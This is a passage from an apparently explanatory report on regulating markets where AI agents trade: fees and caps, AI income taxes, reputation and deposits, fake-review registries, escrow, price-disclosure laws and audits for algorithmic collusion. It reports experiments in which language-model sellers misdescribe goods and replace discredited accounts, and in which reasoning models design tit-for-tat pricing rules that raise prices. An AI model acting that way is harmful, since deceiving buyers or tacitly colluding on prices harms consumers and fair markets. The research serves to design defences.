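Most cases lie between these two. Suppose the value of one more message falls by *b* with each message sent, and the harm it does rises by *k*. If senders value every message by *e* more than the rule-maker expected, the best number of messages rises by *e*/(*b* + *k*). Under a fixed cap the number doesn't change, so it is too low by that amount. Under a fixed fee it rises by *e*/*b*, which is too much by *ek*/[*b*(*b* + *k*)]. The fee's error is *k*/*b* times the cap's, and the loss grows with the square of the error. The loss under the fee is therefore a quarter of the loss under the cap if harm rises half as steeply as value falls, and four times as large if harm rises twice as steeply.

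This favours a fee when messages take up readers' time, since each takes about as long to read as the last, and a cap when too many messages could make a server fail. A platform can also use both, charging a fee in normal conditions and setting a hard limit near the server's capacity. The comparison assumes that the messages allowed under a cap are the most valuable ones, which requires something like an auction of permits. It also assumes that agents respond sensibly to fees, whereas a cap works even if they don't.

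### Taxing AI income

Unlike the corrective fees discussed so far, a tax on the income that AI earns is meant to divide income fairly and help people keep their influence. When a firm replaces a worker with an agent, the worker loses wages, but the firm or its customers gain at least some of that money. The part of the loss that others gain does not lower total surplus, so it does not justify a corrective fee. But if income moves from workers to the owners of AI, taxing it and paying the revenue to everyone would keep resources with people who can no longer earn them.

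A second argument is that governments may lose their usual sources of revenue. Taxes on wages raise less as labour's share of income falls. Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme case in which human consumption falls to zero. A tax on what people buy would then collect nothing, so a government would have to tax the AI's output.

Those who pay a tax to the government may not be the ones who bear it, which economists call the problem of incidence. Suppose one company sells an AI bookkeeper that costs $20 per customer to run. At a price of *P* dollars, 100 − *P* people buy it. The table compares two taxes that raise the same amount.

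| | No tax | $20 tax per customer | 37.5% tax on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $60 | $70 | $60 |
| Customers | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Consumer surplus | $800 | $450 | $800 |
| Profit after tax | $1,600 | $900 | $1,000 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| Total | $2,400 | $1,950 | $2,400 |

The tax per customer raises the price by $10, so buyers bear half of it, and ten of them stop buying. The profit tax falls on the owners. It doesn't change the price, because the same price gives the largest profit before and after tax.

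If many companies sold identical bookkeepers, competition would push the price down to $20, leaving no profit to tax. A $20 tax per customer would raise the price to $40, and buyers would bear all of it. Shahidi and colleagues expect copying to make the supply of agents almost unlimited, which should reduce what suppliers can charge. Much of the gain from AI agents would then go to buyers through low prices, and a tax on AI income would have to fall on profits made elsewhere, such as by the owners of scarce chips or of the best models.

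A profit tax can also discourage investment. If the bookkeeper cost $1,200 to develop, a 37.5% tax on the $1,600 would leave $1,000, and nobody would build it. Letting the company deduct the development cost solves this, because it would pay $150 on the remaining $400 and keep $250.

AI income is hard to define. A bank that uses AI to approve loans earns a single profit from its software, staff, buildings and reputation, and there is no obvious formula for working out how much of it came from the AI. A special tax on AI income would also give the bank a reason to label its software as something else. Taxing all profits alike avoids the need to identify AI income, but companies can still shift profits to countries with lower taxes. An individual country may therefore collect less than it expected or drive AI businesses away.

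The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the further objection that a government living on taxes from a few AI companies would depend on those companies and need its citizens less. Such a government could raise enough money to support everyone but would have less reason to support them. People who were given shares in AI companies would be less exposed to changes in government policy, at least until they sold the shares.

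## Reputation, deposits and penalties

A message fee works because the platform can count messages as agents send them. Buyers discover other harms only after they have paid. An agent selling translations may deliver nonsense, or one selling hotel rooms may charge for a room that doesn't exist. Most markets rely on reputation to deter this. Buyers report what happened, and later buyers avoid sellers with bad records.

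That works only if a bad record costs the seller something, and an owner who can easily replace an agent may lose very little.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a selling agent earns $10 a period from honest work, and its owner values a dollar next period at 95 cents today (a discount factor of 0.95). Honest work from now on is then worth $10 + $9.50 + $9.03 + … = $10/(1 − 0.95) = $200.

The agent could instead steal from a buyer now and return next period under a new identity. Buyers are wary of new identities, so it would earn nothing for ten periods and then $10 a period as before. Its earnings would resume after 11 periods, counting the period of the theft, so they are worth 200 × 0.95¹¹ today, or about $114. Cheating is therefore worth the stolen amount plus $114, which exceeds the $200 from staying honest if the agent steals more than about $86.

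Theft would be profitable above $10 if buyers trusted new identities immediately, but only above $200 if a cheat could never come back. Reputation therefore deters small thefts better than large ones, and how well it works depends on how long a new identity takes to become useful.

### The cost to honest newcomers

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, members of a large population meet at random, choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and can change their names for free. Cooperation survives if established members treat newcomers badly at first, because a cheat who takes a new name then faces that treatment again. Honest newcomers face it too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick proved that when people sometimes make mistakes, no other equilibrium produces much more cooperation.

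The alternative is to charge newcomers for entry and trust them immediately. This keeps out people who would earn too little to recover the fee. Friedman and Resnick also considered free pseudonyms limited to one per person, which would serve some of the purposes of a legal identity check without revealing anyone's name.

The selling agent example shows how much honest newcomers lose. Each rule below is just strict enough to deter a $150 theft on its own.

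| Rule | Level needed | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before the first sale | 27 periods | $150 in lost earnings |
| Entry fee | $147 | $147 |
| Deposit, returned when the agent leaves | about $140 | $28, if the money could earn 1% a period elsewhere |

A wait or a fee must cost a returning cheat about $150, so it costs an honest newcomer about $150 too. A deposit costs honest sellers less because only cheats lose it. No wait is long enough to deter a theft above $200, because the most a wait can take from an agent is all its future earnings.

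### Deposits and the odds of losing them

A deposit, or stake, can also deter theft when reputation alone does not. If new identities earn nothing for ten periods, stealing $150 is worth $264 to the agent, including $114 from later earnings under a new identity, compared with $200 for honesty. A deposit of about $64 closes this gap if the agent is certain to lose it after stealing.

An agent that steals often won't be certain to lose its deposit, because the market needs proof before it takes anyone's money, whereas a bad review may be enough to ruin the agent's reputation. If the agent has an even chance of keeping its deposit, the deposit has to be about $128 to deter theft, twice what would be enough if the loss were certain. If the market can prove only three thefts in ten, the deposit has to be about $213.

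Honest sellers bear the cost of tying up this money. If the owner could earn 5% a period elsewhere, a $64 deposit costs $3.20 a period, almost a third of what honest work earns. A $213 deposit costs more than $10 a period, so an honest agent would lose money by working. Paying interest on deposits would reduce this cost, and so would better evidence, because the market could then require smaller deposits.

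A market can also take an honest seller's deposit by mistake. A 2% chance per period of wrongly losing $64 costs the seller another $1.28 a period on average. Mistakes also weaken deterrence, which depends on the difference between a cheat's chance of losing the deposit and an honest seller's. If a market decided disputes by tossing a coin, no deposit, however large, would deter cheating.

A fine would have the same effect as a deposit if the market's operator could find the owner and the owner could pay. A deposit requires neither, which makes it useful where agents trade anonymously.

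### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

In the example so far, the agent could steal the same amount whatever its reputation. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent whose reputation also determines how much money it handles. Buyers entrust it with more money as its average rating rises and its record gets longer. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals a share of that money and starts again with little reputation. If it works honestly, it also chooses how much effort to make, and more effort improves its future ratings.

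The next table applies their formulas to an agent that can handle at most $1,000 of business a period. The other values come from their simulations. The agent either keeps 6% of the business as its fee or steals 70% of it. Returning under a new identity after a theft costs $50, and the new identity handles $10 of business a period. Reputation changes so slowly that the business never grows back. The deposit is 10% of the volume of business, and holding it costs 3% a period. The discount factor is 0.9.

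| Volume per period | Deposit | Value of honest work | Value of cheating once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | none | $120 | $95 |
| $1,000 | none | $600 | $655 |
| $200 | $20 | $114 | $75 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $570 | $555 |

Without a deposit, the smaller agent stays honest and the larger one steals, even though the larger one has more future business to lose. Each extra $100 of volume adds $60 to the value of honest work but $70 to the amount the agent can steal. Above about $446 of volume a period, the agent gains more from stealing than from honest work. If the owner were more patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, the same $100 would add $120 to the value of honest work, so a better reputation would make the agent more honest.

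A marketplace that lets trusted sellers handle unlimited sums may give them a reason to cheat. Gatta and colleagues tie the deposit to transaction volume, so it grows with the possible gain from cheating. In the table, a 10% deposit is enough to stop both agents from cheating.

In their model, a cheat may also either have to start again under a new identity or continue under the old one with a lower rating but most of its record intact. The second outcome deters an established seller less. For example, a seller with 1,000 five-star reviews that receives one star for a theft still averages 4.996. A market that averages ratings should therefore treat proven theft separately, by closing the account or wiping its record.

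In the model, deposits also reduce the effort honest agents make. An agent works harder partly to attract more business, but more business requires a larger deposit, which makes each extra sale less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

The main results of Gatta and colleagues assume that holding a deposit costs less than the agent's fee, which may not be true when deposits are large. Suppose the fee is 6% of the volume, the deposit is half the volume, and holding it costs 15% of its value each period. The holding cost is then 7.5% of the volume, so honest work loses money. They suggest that such "over-staking" could make cheating attractive in more situations, but leave the analysis to future work. Honest sellers might also leave, while an agent that planned to steal next week would need to hold its deposit for only a week.

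### The Lemon Market

The model assumes that agents weigh their whole future correctly, which the pricing experiments give reason to doubt. Karten and colleagues tested how language models trade in a market where identities are easy to replace. In their "Lemon Market", 12 sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. Buyers see a description, a price and the seller's rating, but learn the car's true quality only after buying it.

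One dishonest party runs some of the 12 seller accounts. It sells only cars in poor condition, each worth $5,000 to a buyer, and describes them as being in better condition. A car in mint condition costs at least $42,500, so a buyer who believes the description can lose $37,500. Buyers then vote on whether the description was accurate, and a seller's rating is the share of positive votes among its last ten. When a dishonest account's rating falls below 0.3, the party replaces it with a new account, which starts with a rating of 0.8.

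When the dishonest party controlled three accounts, a quarter of the sellers, it took less than 5% of sales revenue, whichever of three models the buyers used. With nine accounts, three-quarters of the sellers, it took 10–17%. Its share of revenue was well below its share of sellers in both cases, so buyers were avoiding many of the bad offers. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the ratings of dishonest accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but Karten and colleagues found that buyers did not use this difference consistently.

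Buyers also made fewer purchases, placing about ten bids a round when three accounts were dishonest and six when nine accounts were. Some of the drop may be due to suspicion, which harms honest sellers too, but buyers also had only three honest sellers left to buy from.

In a market with six dishonest accounts, prompting buyers to check whether the price, rating and description were consistent cut the dishonest party's share by roughly 30% and brought buyers from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. Instead of changing the agents with a prompt, a rule-maker could change the starting rating. At 0.8, a new account looks more trustworthy than the dishonest accounts it replaces, so newcomers start with trust they have not earned. Karten and colleagues did not report testing a lower starting rating or a deposit, and they ran each version only three times.

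### Reviews for less than a cent

In the Lemon Market, only buyers could vote, but real registries for AI agents can be easier to manipulate. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, has separate registries for identities, reviews and independent checks of an agent's work. Owners can keep an identity for as long as they want, but it need not be traceable to a known person or company.

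*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* measured how the registries work in practice on three blockchains. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, summarise its results:

| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as possible members of coordinated campaigns | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
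| Typical cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The study flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source. This is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because colleagues or customers of the same service might also share a source of funds. Over 98% of reviews came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, which is more direct evidence of weakness. On each blockchain, a single top score was enough to lift the typical rated agent above 90, the level the study used to represent trust.

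The value of a fake review depends on what buyers will agree to because of it. If a buyer's agent will send $100 to any seller rated above 90, a seller on Base can qualify by spending about a quarter of a cent on fake reviews. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) recommends tying each review to a transaction that others can verify, grouping reviewers who share a source of funds, and limiting how much each group can affect a rating. Its proposed filter would stop owners from reviewing their own agents through other accounts they had funded.

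Proof of payment alone would not be enough, because a seller that pays itself $100 loses only the transaction fee.

### AgentValve and Anduin

Two proposed systems try to make fake accounts useless even when anyone can create them. AgentValve limits how much money buyers can lose to a dishonest seller, and Anduin ranks sellers a buyer has not used before.

AgentValve records how many dollars each agent trusts another with. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough unused capacity connects the buyer to the seller. For example, if a booking agent trusts a travel site with $10 and the travel site trusts a hotel with $10, the booking agent can pay the hotel up to $10 through that chain. The system reserves this capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback releases it, and bad feedback removes it permanently.

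Suppose honest agents trust a fraudster's accounts with $20 in total. The fraudster can open 10,000 more accounts that all vouch for one another, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to come out of that $20, so the new accounts don't increase what honest buyers can lose. The fraudster can still earn more trust by serving buyers well for a while, so the limit doesn't remove the temptation to cheat that Gatta and colleagues model.

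A malicious buyer could also attack AgentValve by leaving bad feedback for honest sellers, which uses up the trust that other buyers need. To limit this, AgentValve requires buyers to earn trust first by paying honest sellers, and it caps the length of each chain. With a cap of four links, a malicious buyer who pays honest sellers $100 can destroy at most $300 of trust between honest agents.

Ramji and colleagues designed Anduin to work from existing payment records. For a given buyer, it finds other buyers who use the same sellers and checks whom else they pay. Suppose the buyer has paid a weather service $5, and another customer has paid the same service $3 and a translator $8. In Anduin's basic version, the translator's rating from that connection is $3, the smallest of the three payments.

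A dishonest translator could create the other customer and have it pay $8 to the translator's own account, which costs almost nothing. But the fake customer would also have to spend $3 at the weather service, which the translator would not get back. This protection fails if the translator already owns a service that the buyer uses.

Ramji and colleagues tested the rating system Anduin on the x402 payment records for 813 buyers. Manipulating its ratings cost an attacker 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a common method that counts shared customers. The seller ranked first by Anduin's best version was also the one the buyer chose next for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when sellers were ranked by number of customers.

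These results show that Anduin can predict purchases and make manipulation expensive. They are weaker evidence about quality, because the records include payments but not complaints. A buyer who paid once and received nonsense still counts in the seller's favour until the payment is too old to include. Whether 20% is enough also depends on how much an attacker can steal. An attacker who would have to spend $8 to reach the top of a buyer's list has no reason to do it for a one-cent sale, but might for a $100 sale.

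| | AgentValve | Anduin |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Limits what honest buyers can lose | Makes a false rating expensive |
| Burden on new sellers | They pay a fee for their first trust | They have no rating until a connected buyer pays them |
| Running cost | $0.04–0.21 for a common payment | No change to the payment itself |
| Main weakness | Someone must choose the first trusted agents | It cannot see whether buyers were satisfied |

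Both systems put newcomers at a disadvantage, as Friedman and Resnick's result would suggest. Their costs make them suitable for different purchases. The median x402 payment is one cent, so AgentValve would cost at least four times as much as a typical purchase. It makes more sense for a $100 job, where a buyer could also use Anduin to decide which sellers to consider.

### Escrow and disputes

Escrow directly reduces what a seller can gain by cheating. A third party, or a program on a blockchain, holds the buyer's money until the seller has done the work. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard for escrowed jobs. A client puts money into the contract, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the contract pays the provider or refunds the client. The standard's designers were responding to trade between agents that had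 no escrow or checks and was worth $3 million, an unaudited figure.

Escrow protects only the price of the job. If a client gives an accounting agent access to its bank account and agrees to pay a $20 fee, holding back the $20 won't deter a theft of $5,000. A proposed extension, discussed in the forum thread *ERC-8183*, would let the client also claim against a deposit made by the provider. The proposal treats each job separately, so if one agent supplies bad data and a second uses it to write a bad report, the client claims against the second agent's deposit, even though the first caused the problem.

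Ramji and colleagues object that evaluation costs too much for small purchases. Their example of a minimum charge is $1, which is 100 times the median payment. A market could reduce this cost by checking purchases at random. If it paid $1 to check one purchase in a thousand, the cost would average a tenth of a cent per purchase. To deter a seller who gained a cent from each fraud, the deposit would have to be more than $10, because the seller would lose it about once in a thousand frauds. But sellers would have to agree to this before they traded, and Ramji and colleagues wanted a system that required no such agreement.

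OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, combines several of these ideas in a marketplace for AI agents. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that OKX.AI opened on 30 June 2026. Developers list agents and their prices on one side of the market, and agents post tasks on the other. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), complex jobs settle through escrow, while standard services charge per request.

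Claude Marketplaces' *Okx Agent Task* describes a system in which other AI agents vote on disputes between a client and a provider. Each of these evaluators first submits a scrambled version of its vote, which it cannot change, and reveals the vote afterwards. This "commit-reveal" procedure prevents evaluators from copying one another.

It is less clear how much of this worked when the marketplace opened. OKX's announcement of its payment standard, *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments*, listed escrow and dispute resolution as "coming soon". The news report *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* said the same about these features in the marketplace, which conflicts with The Block's account. The marketplace is therefore more useful as an example of how such a system could work than as evidence that it reduces fraud.

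Evaluators need a reason to judge carefully. A market can make each one post a stake and take it from those who vote with the minority. But this rewards agreement, and evaluators that run on the same model may agree because they make the same mistake. It can also penalise honest evaluators. If five evaluators each stake $20 in a dispute over $500, a provider who secretly runs three of them wins the case and keeps the $500, while the two honest evaluators each lose $20. The market therefore has to limit false identities among evaluators as well as sellers, for example by choosing evaluators at random from a large group of owners it has identified.

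## Reporting and disclosure duties

A market can keep a deposit, fine an owner or close an account only if someone can establish what the agent did. Reporting duties are meant to provide the evidence for this. They can require a firm to inform the other party to a deal (the counterparty), the rule-maker or the public.

A report changes behaviour only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In the booking game, suppose the site told agent A how often agent B flooded. Flooding would still be A's best choice, so the report would change nothing. But the site could use the same record to charge B for flooding.

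| Audience | Example of a duty | What the audience can do |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | Say that an AI agent is negotiating, or that an algorithm set the price | Ask for a person, compare prices or walk away |
| Rule-maker | Hand over logs, incident reports or pricing strategies | Investigate, impose penalties or change the rules |
| Everyone | Publish prices or records of misconduct, such as the public sanctions in *Institutional AI* | Choose another seller, or watch competitors |

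A notice is of little use to a counterparty with no alternative, such as a tenant whose local landlords all use the same rent-setting software. Rule-makers have more power, but they need records that connect a harm to whoever caused it. Responsibility is hard to trace when many agents contribute to one outcome, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands".

### New York's price notice

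New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act (2025) imposes a disclosure duty owed to counterparties. A business that uses a consumer's personal data to set that consumer's price must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (quoted in Volokh, 2025, *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*).

The notice does not show whether the data raised or lowered the price, so a shopper offered a room at $110 sees the same words as one offered it at $90. To benefit from the notice, the shopper has to look elsewhere or ask for a price without giving personal data. Many people won't bother, but a buyer's agent could do both in seconds.

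The National Retail Federation sued to block the law, arguing that it violated the First Amendment right to free speech. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on 8 October 2025, which ended the state's pause on enforcement during the suit, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York*. The federation appealed, according to MLex's *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling* (2025). The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026), filed on 10 February, defended the law, and EPIC (2026), a privacy group, supported it a week later. The law remains enforceable unless the appeals court overturns Rakoff's decision.

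Two later rulings show where such laws are vulnerable. In August 2026 the same appeals court struck down a New York City law that made food delivery apps give restaurants their customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. The Daily Record's *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional, appeals court rules* (2026) reports that the court objected to forcing the apps to disclose information about their customers rather than about their own services. The court thought the city could have asked customers to opt in. The pricing law is easier to defend on this point because it requires a seller to state a fact about its own price.

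In September, another judge temporarily blocked part of New York's law on rent-setting software. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that the judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, and called the decision a "close call". The blocked provision restricted how landlords could use the recommendations, whereas a disclosure law doesn't limit what sellers charge. Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Law Decision Provides Map for Compliance* suggests that courts may accept notices that are factual, avoid moral judgements and are proportionate to the government's aim.

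### Order records in financial markets

Financial regulators receive much fuller records. Since 2018, EU rules have required traders to flag orders generated by an algorithm and to identify the algorithm. High-frequency traders must also keep time-ordered records of every order, including cancellations. In the United States, regulators needed almost five months to publish their full account of the 2010 Flash Crash. In 2012, the SEC ordered exchanges and FINRA to create the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders for shares and options from receipt to trade or cancellation.

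These records help a regulator trace a faulty program to its owner. Collusion is harder to find this way, because a log can contain a high price but not the seller's reason for choosing it.

### Testing for collusion from sales records

In the US, sellers who keep prices high without communicating are generally not breaking the law. Courts look for an agreement, partly because it is unclear how a judge could order a firm to ignore its rivals' likely reactions. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that any seller can pass, whatever its rivals do. A seller passes if it charged the prices that earned it the most, given what its rivals were charging at the time.

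A colluding seller fails the test because it passes up profitable price cuts, which gives it high regret. Regret is calculated without counting the threat of retaliation that discouraged price cuts in Lee's market, so it can help detect collusion.

The audit uses a strict version called calibrated regret. For each price a seller charged, it asks how much more the seller would have earned by substituting another price every time:

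R = max over σ of (1/*T*) Σ [*u*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

Here *p*ₜ is the price charged in round *t*, *u*ₜ(*p*) is the profit the seller would have made at price *p* in that round, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another or leaves it unchanged. *T* is the number of rounds.

Suppose a hotel spends $40 to provide each room. On nine days in ten it charges $90, sells 10 rooms and makes a profit of $500. On the other days, chosen at random, it charges $80, sells 15 rooms and makes $600. Charging $80 instead of $90 would add $100 in profit on nine days in ten, so the hotel's regret averages $90 a day.

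Ordinary regret, which compares a seller's results with the best single price, can miss collusion. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers hold their price at 0.66, when competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55. One of them can recognise customers with low budgets and charges them 0.30. By my arithmetic, it makes 0.178 per customer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could make with the best single price, so its ordinary regret is not positive. But it would make another 0.013 if it charged 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret counts that missed gain.

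An auditor cannot observe what a seller would have sold at a price it did not charge. The test gets round this in four steps:

1. The seller records each price, the quantity sold, and the probabilities with which its program chose between prices.
2. The auditor divides each quantity by the probability of the price charged. If the hotel has a one-in-ten chance of charging $80 and sells 15 rooms at that price, the day counts as 150 rooms. Days at other prices count as zero, so the average comes out at the correct 15.
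3. The auditor calculates the seller's regret for every production cost it might plausibly have, and keeps the lowest figure.
4. The auditor adds a margin of error, which is larger if the record is short or the program rarely tried some prices. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level.

The margin puts the burden of proof on sellers, because a seller with too little data fails. A competent pricing program can produce the data by choosing a random price in a small share of rounds.

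*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the need for sellers to try every price. For each untried price, its audit assumes the highest sales that the data allow. If the hotel sold 16 rooms at $70 and never tried $80, the auditor would assume it could also have sold 16 at $80, because raising a price should not increase sales. The hotel passes if its regret is low even on that assumption.

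### What the audit misses

A seller can pass the audit by acting as though its costs are higher than they are. If the hotel's rooms cost $60 instead of $40, the hotel would make $300 a day at either price and so have no regret. An auditor who accepts $60 as plausible would clear it. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, colluding Q-learning sellers failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but had low estimated regret when the range of costs the auditor allowed extended far above the true cost. The regulator may need to investigate costs separately, or require suppliers of pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter. A seller can also overcharge and still pass by ignoring information that would have led it to lower its prices.

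The audit can fail sellers who are merely bad at pricing, such as the GPT sellers in Lee's market, whose prices were higher than even a cartel would charge. Hartline and colleagues reply that good pricing algorithms are readily available, so nobody has a sound business reason to use a poor one. This argument seems less convincing for a small shop that lets a general-purpose AI agent set its prices. Such an agent may also have no record of the probabilities the audit needs.

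The amount of data needed may be the biggest obstacle. Their formula gives a number of rounds that would guarantee a given margin of error. The cases below use 95% confidence and a margin of 5% of the highest possible price, for a seller with at most one unit to sell per round.

| Price levels | Minimum chance of trying each price | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 5.1 million |
| 10 | 1% | 6.8 billion |

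A seller that changed its price every second would take about 215 years to reach 6.8 billion rounds. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so less data may often be enough, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the method suits online markets with very frequent transactions.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) proposes an audit that needs no price history or cost estimates. The auditor freezes the sellers' pricing programs, tests how each would respond to every combination of prices, and draws a map with an arrow from each combination to the one the programs would set next. Programs that punish price cuts and then return to a high price tend to produce recognisable patterns, such as many arrows leading to the same place. In tests on Q-learning programs, two measures of these patterns correlated strongly with a standard profit-based index of collusion. But the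 method requires access to the programs, and a language model that rewrites its own notes would be hard to freeze in a representative state.

### Licences that failing providers decline

Both audits are meant to detect misconduct in firms already trading. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can design rules under which providers that would pass a standard choose to enter the market and those that would fail choose to stay out.

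In one proposed scheme, a provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence caps the provider's earnings at a level that depends on how its system performs in tests. The regulator designs the menu so that a non-compliant provider cannot expect to recover the fee under any licence, while a compliant provider can expect a profit under at least one.

Suppose booking agents must get more than 90% of bookings right, and entry costs $10,000. The licence starts at $10,000. Each correct test booking raises it by one-eighteenth, and each mistake halves it. At exactly 90% accuracy, the expected gains and losses cancel out. After 20 tests, the expected results are:

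| Accuracy | Expected licence value | Expected profit after fee | Chance of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $17,300 | $7,300 | 74% |
| 90% | $10,000 | $0 | 39% |
| 85% | $5,700 | −$4,300 | 18% |

The provider knows more about its agent than the regulator does, and the fee makes it act on that knowledge. But a good provider has about a one-in-four chance of losing money, a risk that a small company may be unable to take. The scheme also assumes that providers can predict their results and care about their average result. Companies may do this better than the AI agents in the pricing experiments, although an overconfident company would still enter.

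Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme is possible only if randomly switching between two failing systems always produces another failing system. (A technical condition about borderline cases also applies.) Checklists often break this rule. Suppose a booking agent must serve at least 80% of English speakers and 80% of Spanish speakers correctly. Model A serves 95% of English speakers and 70% of Spanish speakers correctly, and model B does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that picks between them with equal probability for each customer passes, with 82.5% for both groups.

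No licence can keep out both models and admit the mixture. The mixture's expected earnings are the average of the two models' expected earnings, so if neither model can recover the fee, the mixture can't either. The regulator could exclude such mixtures, but this would also exclude some compliant providers. It could instead set a standard for average accuracy across the two groups, but then model A would pass with 82.5% while getting 30% of Spanish speakers' bookings wrong.

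Singh and colleagues tried their approach on image classifiers meant to tell land birds from waterbirds. In the training photos, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. With an entry fee of 15 and a maximum licence of 250, the model trained to avoid this mistake reached the maximum, while the one that relied on backgrounds never recovered its fee. The experiment tested the calculation but involved no companies deciding whether to enter.

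### Danish concrete

Publishing information can backfire because sellers read it too. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority was concerned that buyers of ready-mixed concrete could not compare prices, because producers published list prices but gave individual customers large, confidential discounts. The authority decided to collect actual invoice prices and publish them for each producer, hoping that builders would shop around and push prices down.

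*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) examined what happened when the authority published concrete prices. The authority sampled two grades of concrete at 18 production sites around Copenhagen, around Aarhus and in Northern Jutland. It published each site's list price, average price and average of the five lowest prices, usually after a three-month delay. Within a year, average prices for these grades rose by 15–20%, while general inflation was 1–2%. Around Aarhus, different producers' prices also moved closer together.

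Their explanation is that secret discounts had kept the market competitive. Secrecy matters because it delays rivals' response. By Lee's figures, if rivals notice a price cut after one period, the seller gains 0.14 and then loses 0.60 in a five-period price war. If they take five periods to notice, the seller gains 0.70 and the cut is profitable. Publication helped Danish producers find out who was discounting, which made discounts less attractive.

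Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations:

- **Demand:** Construction was recovering, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994, but it remained below its 1991 level.
- **Capacity:** In 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, producers had used only about 41% of their production capacity and 62% of their delivery capacity.
- **Costs:** Wages and energy prices barely moved, and the price of cement fell.

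The regional pattern also supports their account. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the sampled producers supplied nearly the whole local market. They rose less in Copenhagen, where the authority sampled only half the sites, and in Northern Jutland, where producers were too far apart to compete much. The published prices start in January 1994, so they cannot show whether prices were already rising. Even so, the authority concluded that list and actual prices had converged only because actual prices rose, and it ended publication in 1996.

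Concrete Products (2013) reports that Britain's Competition Commission was considering the opposite remedy, restricting the cement market data that the government and producers released, because such data could help sellers coordinate.

AI sellers could make public prices riskier, because they can check every rival continuously. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), people designed rules that set prices in response to a competitor's price over 50 periods. Average prices were highest when the software offered a ready-made "tit-for-tat" rule. When reasoning language models designed the rules, prices were substantially higher than with people, often because the models chose tit-for-tat. Models without reasoning kept prices low. Rivals' prices were visible throughout, so the experiment does not measure the effect of hiding them.

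### Who should see what, and when

Buyers need to know what they would pay now. They have much less use for a list of what each seller charged other customers last quarter, which is what a cartel needs to catch members who cheat. A rule-maker could therefore divide the information like this:

| Information | Buyer or buyer's agent | Rule-maker | Rivals and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current offers | Before buying | Immediately | Where buyers need them to compare sellers |
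| Prices each seller actually charged | Own purchases only | Immediately | Averages over many sellers, after a long delay |
| Pricing records and costs | Never | For audits | Never |
| Proven misconduct | Before buying | Immediately | Once proven |

Delay alone may not be enough. Danish prices rose even though the figures were usually three months old, and rivals can make up for slow detection by threatening a longer price war. Averages over many sellers give more protection because they do not reveal who offered a discount. In a market with two sellers, however, each can work out the other's price from the average and its own.

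Private offers can also leak. A hotel could send an agent posing as a customer to collect its rivals' discounts. Registering agents' owners makes this easier to detect, but the hotel could still pay an outsider to request the offers.

### Cost, trade secrets and false reports

Keeping records costs money, and the regret audit adds to that cost by making sellers try prices they expect to be worse. For a seller with one unit to sell, the paper's formula puts the extra regret per round at no more than 10% of the highest possible price if the program chooses prices randomly in 10% of rounds. That could still exceed the profit of a seller with thin margins. A rule-maker could limit the audit to large sellers, and a platform that already processes every sale could keep most of the records itself.

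Firms may also object that reports expose trade secrets. This is a strong objection to inspecting source code, which could leak. A neural network's code also reveals little about how the program will behave. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) argues for auditing observable data instead, because this leaves firms free to keep and improve their algorithms. But price probabilities and costs are sensitive too, so the rule-maker has to keep them confidential. If rivals obtained this data, the audit could repeat the Danish mistake.

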